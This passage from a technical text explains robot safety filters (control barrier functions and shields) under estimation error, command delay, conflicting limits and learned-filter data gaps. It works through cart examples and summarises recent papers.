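*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares two kinds of safety filter that account for estimation error. Point-based filters evaluate the barrier condition at the estimated state and add a margin, but they tend to allow collisions as the error grows. Set-based filters require a command that is safe for every state the robot might be in, which can make them too cautious. Suppose a robot approaches a post, and its state estimate is too uncertain to show whether it is slightly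 left or right of centre. Steering left is best in one case and steering right in the other, so a filter that needs one command for both may prevent the robot from going around the post.

Their own filter combines the two approaches. Write the true barrier condition as a(x) + b(x)·u ≥ 0, where a describes what happens without a command and b the command's effect. The filter uses the worst value of a over all possible states, but takes b from the estimate x̂:

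min a(s) + b(x̂)·u ≥ 0

The only remaining danger is that the command's real effect is worse than estimated. After computing u, the filter can check whether the left-hand side is large enough to cover the worst case. If it is, the true condition holds.

For example, suppose the cart moves at exactly 0.8 m/s and its position is between 0.7 and 0.8 m. With h = 1 − p − v²/4 and α = 2, the estimated position of 0.75 m would require an acceleration of −1.55 m/s², but the worst case, 0.8 m, requires −1.8 m/s². Because b depends only on the speed, the −1.8 m/s² command is safe for every possible position.

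Rober and colleagues also trained a neural network to replace the worst-case calculation, which made the filter faster and less cautious but removed the guarantee. With the learned filter, a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, got through an obstacle field despite position errors that made it collide when using a standard barrier filter. The position error stayed constant within each simulated run in the last stage of training, but it drifted on the real robot. The robot's success is encouraging, but it doesn't establish safety under other patterns of drift.

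Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, instead use the fact that a smooth controller can't react too strongly to a small error. If the estimate is off by at most δ, and the command changes by at most L per unit of state, the command differs by at most Lδ from the one for the true state. That changes ḣ by at most ‖b‖Lδ, so they require

ḣ + αh ≥ γ₁‖b‖ + γ₂²‖b‖²

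If Lδ ≤ γ₁, the original safe set stays safe. For larger errors, h can fall no lower than −(Lδ − γ₁)²/(4αγ₂²). With L = 10, γ₁ = 0.5, γ₂ = 1 and α = 2, the filter keeps the cart within its limit for position errors up to 5 cm, and an error of 8 cm could put the cart about 1.1 cm past it. The theorem doesn't apply to a backup check that jumps from +1 to −2 m/s², because no finite L holds across that jump.

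The approach builds on *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025), whose filter can be designed without knowing how large the error is. Knowing the error still helps, because constant values of γ₁ and γ₂ can make the filter too cautious. Daş and colleagues therefore adjust these values while the machine runs, by sampling states around the estimate and computing how much the command changes, although sampling can miss the largest change. They tested the method on a tracked robot that estimated its position from cameras and motion sensors, and reported better overall performance than with earlier versions.

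On another ground robot, *ORN-CBF* (2025) found that model errors and measurement noise sometimes pushed the barrier value slightly below zero. A small buffer zone around the obstacles still prevented collisions. The paper used only ten runs per method, and ten runs without a collision would be compatible with a collision rate of 26%.

Shields have the same problem when they can't observe the full state. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) tracks every state that fits the observations so far and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. On the dry track from the shielding section, a cart at speed 1 may accelerate at position 1 but not at position 2. If its sensor can't distinguish the two positions, the shield has to block acceleration at both.

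### Commands arrive late

Suppose commands take effect after 0.1 seconds, and the cart is at 0.7 m, moving at 0.8 m/s. Without the delay, it could stop safely at 0.86 m. But if the previous command was +2 m/s², the cart will be at 0.79 m and moving at 1 m/s before a new command takes effect, so it can stop no earlier than 1.04 m.

A safety layer can compensate for the delay by using the commands already sent to predict the state when a new command will take effect. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) proves that this works if the earlier commands keep the machine safe until then and the prediction errors are small. With larger errors, the proof guarantees only that the machine stays in an enlarged version of the safe set. Engineers can detect the delay by comparing when commands change with when measured accelerations change. Allowing for the delay means braking earlier,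 and the prediction fails if the delay is longer than expected.

Slow sensing has a similar effect. In a drone experiment with ORN-CBF, the obstacle map updated ten times a second. At 1 m/s, a drone could travel 10 cm between updates, no matter how quickly its filter responded.

The filter's computing time adds to the delay and limits how often it can check the state. This time can be small for simple machines. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports a worst case of 28 microseconds on an electric motor drive, out of 150 available. If a filter must run more slowly, the engineer can add a margin for the distance the machine could cover between checks (see the section on measuring violations).

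### The machine is already outside the protected set

A layer's guarantee covers only runs that start inside the protected set, as Jin and colleagues state for their shield.

A machine can also leave the set because the limit moves. If the cart is at 0.8 m and moving at 0.8 m/s, it can stop no earlier than 0.96 m. If a person then steps onto the track and the limit moves to 0.9 m, no command can prevent a violation. To avoid this, the layer would have to allow for where people might step next, which means keeping the cart slow whenever someone is nearby.

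Such a failure appears in the log as a negative barrier value or a step with no safe command. The layer then needs a fallback rule, for which *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests either a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or the action with the lowest risk. The motor-drive filter can bring the state back from a larger surrounding region, but only gradually, so the state may already have broken a hard limit. *Physical AI* adds that the layer must take over early enough to allow for sensing and switching delays, and that it needs a rule for returning control to the policy.

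### Limits are missing or conflict

A layer can also cause an accident by enforcing the limits it was given. Suppose the cart carries a tall box whose centre of mass is 50 cm above the floor and 7.5 cm behind its front edge. The box tips over if the cart brakes harder than about 1.5 m/s². A layer that enforces only the position limit will brake at 2 m/s², tip the box, and log the intervention as a success.

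Adding a braking limit of 1.5 m/s² keeps the box from tipping, though the cart then has to approach the mark more slowly. The engineer first has to discover that the box can tip, because the safety layer's calculations won't reveal it. Similarly, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shield can keep a machine out of states marked "collision" but can't ensure that a camera system classifies an object correctly.

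Several limits can also be impossible to satisfy together, even if the machine could satisfy each one separately. Suppose a second cart follows the first, and the two must stay at least 0.2 m apart. The first cart is at 0.8 m and the second at 0.5 m, both moving at 0.8 m/s. The second can brake at only 1 m/s², so it cannot stop before 0.82 m. The first would have to continue to at least 1.02 m to keep its distance, past its position limit.

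Separate safety checks for position and distance would both have accepted the state. The solution is to compute one protected set for all the limits together, which takes more computation and leaves less room to move. Daş and colleagues combine several obstacles into one smooth barrier function, mainly to have fewer parameters to tune. But combining the limits doesn't by itself prove that the machine can obey them all. Kushwaha and Biron list a related open problem, the conflict between safety and stability conditions when the model is uncertain.

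The designer has to decide in advance which limit can be broken if no safe command exists. Carr and colleagues warn that a shield designed only to avoid bad states may eventually block every action. They prevent this by also requiring that the machine can still reach its goal.

### The filter was learned from too little data

A learned filter can be wrong wherever it has little data. Suppose a network learns the cart's stopping distance from runs at up to 1 m/s and extends the curve as a straight line beyond that. At 2 m/s, it predicts 0.75 m, but the cart needs 1 m to stop. Nothing in the network's output shows that this prediction is less reliable than the others.

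Ju and colleagues average only the lowest estimates from several networks, which can reveal such errors. For example, if five networks estimate the probability of staying safe as 95%, 90%, 90%, 85% and 40%, the average of all five is 80%, but the average of the lowest two is 62.5%. Networks trained on the same data can still make the same error, so similar estimates don't prove that the estimates are right.

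Their filter also allows more slack when the networks disagree. With σ for the disagreement, λ for the price of slack and a for the effect of the command on the safety estimate, the filter corrects this fraction of any shortfall:

‖a‖² / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ)

If ‖a‖, σ and λ are all 1, the filter corrects only half of the predicted violation. The cautious average makes the filter intervene earlier, but greater disagreement among the networks makes each correction weaker. Weakening the correction this way is questionable for a hard limit, since the networks are likely to disagree most in unfamiliar states.

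Ju and colleagues took a simulated Go2 trained on flat ground and tested it on flat and uneven ground, with random command changes or sudden pushes. Plain PPO failed quickly even when the command changes were infrequent. A learned barrier filter raised the success rate, and Ju and colleagues' own filter raised it further, but success still fell as the disturbances became more frequent. The best horizon was 25 steps (half a second), and 50 was too long.

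The remedy is more data from rare and dangerous states, which is expensive to collect on a real machine. Until then, the designer can keep the machine within the speeds and conditions covered by training. A limit of 1 m/s would prevent the network's error at 2 m/s.

### Does the layer only move trust from the policy to the model?

A sceptic could argue that a safety layer only shifts the engineer's trust from the policy to the model, the sensors and the list of limits, which might also be wrong.

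The cart's brakes, position sensor and delay are much easier to check than a neural network. An engineer can measure the braking with the heaviest load, compare the sensor with a tape measure and time the delay. If 300 brake tests under representative conditions all reach 1.6 m/s², the engineer can be 95% confident that at most 1% of stops will fall short. Retraining the policy doesn't invalidate these results, but it makes earlier tests of the policy much less informative.

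The engineer can then include all the measured errors in the layer. Suppose the brakes deliver at least 1.6 m/s², the position is accurate to 2 cm, and the cart continues at constant speed for up to 0.1 seconds before braking. At a measured position of 0.8 m, the allowed speed v must satisfy

0.1v + v²/3.2 ≤ 0.18

The highest safe speed at that point is then 0.62 m/s, almost a third lower than the 0.89 m/s possible under ideal conditions. But the engineer knows which measurements would have to be wrong for the cart to cross its limit.

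The case against an external safety layer is stronger when the layer itself is learned. Checking that a network's error stays below 5 cm in every state can be as hard as checking the policy. The layer and the policy may also share a sensor, so one fault gives both wrong readings. Brakes wear out, loads change and people move the limits, so tests done before installation have to be repeated while the machine is in use.
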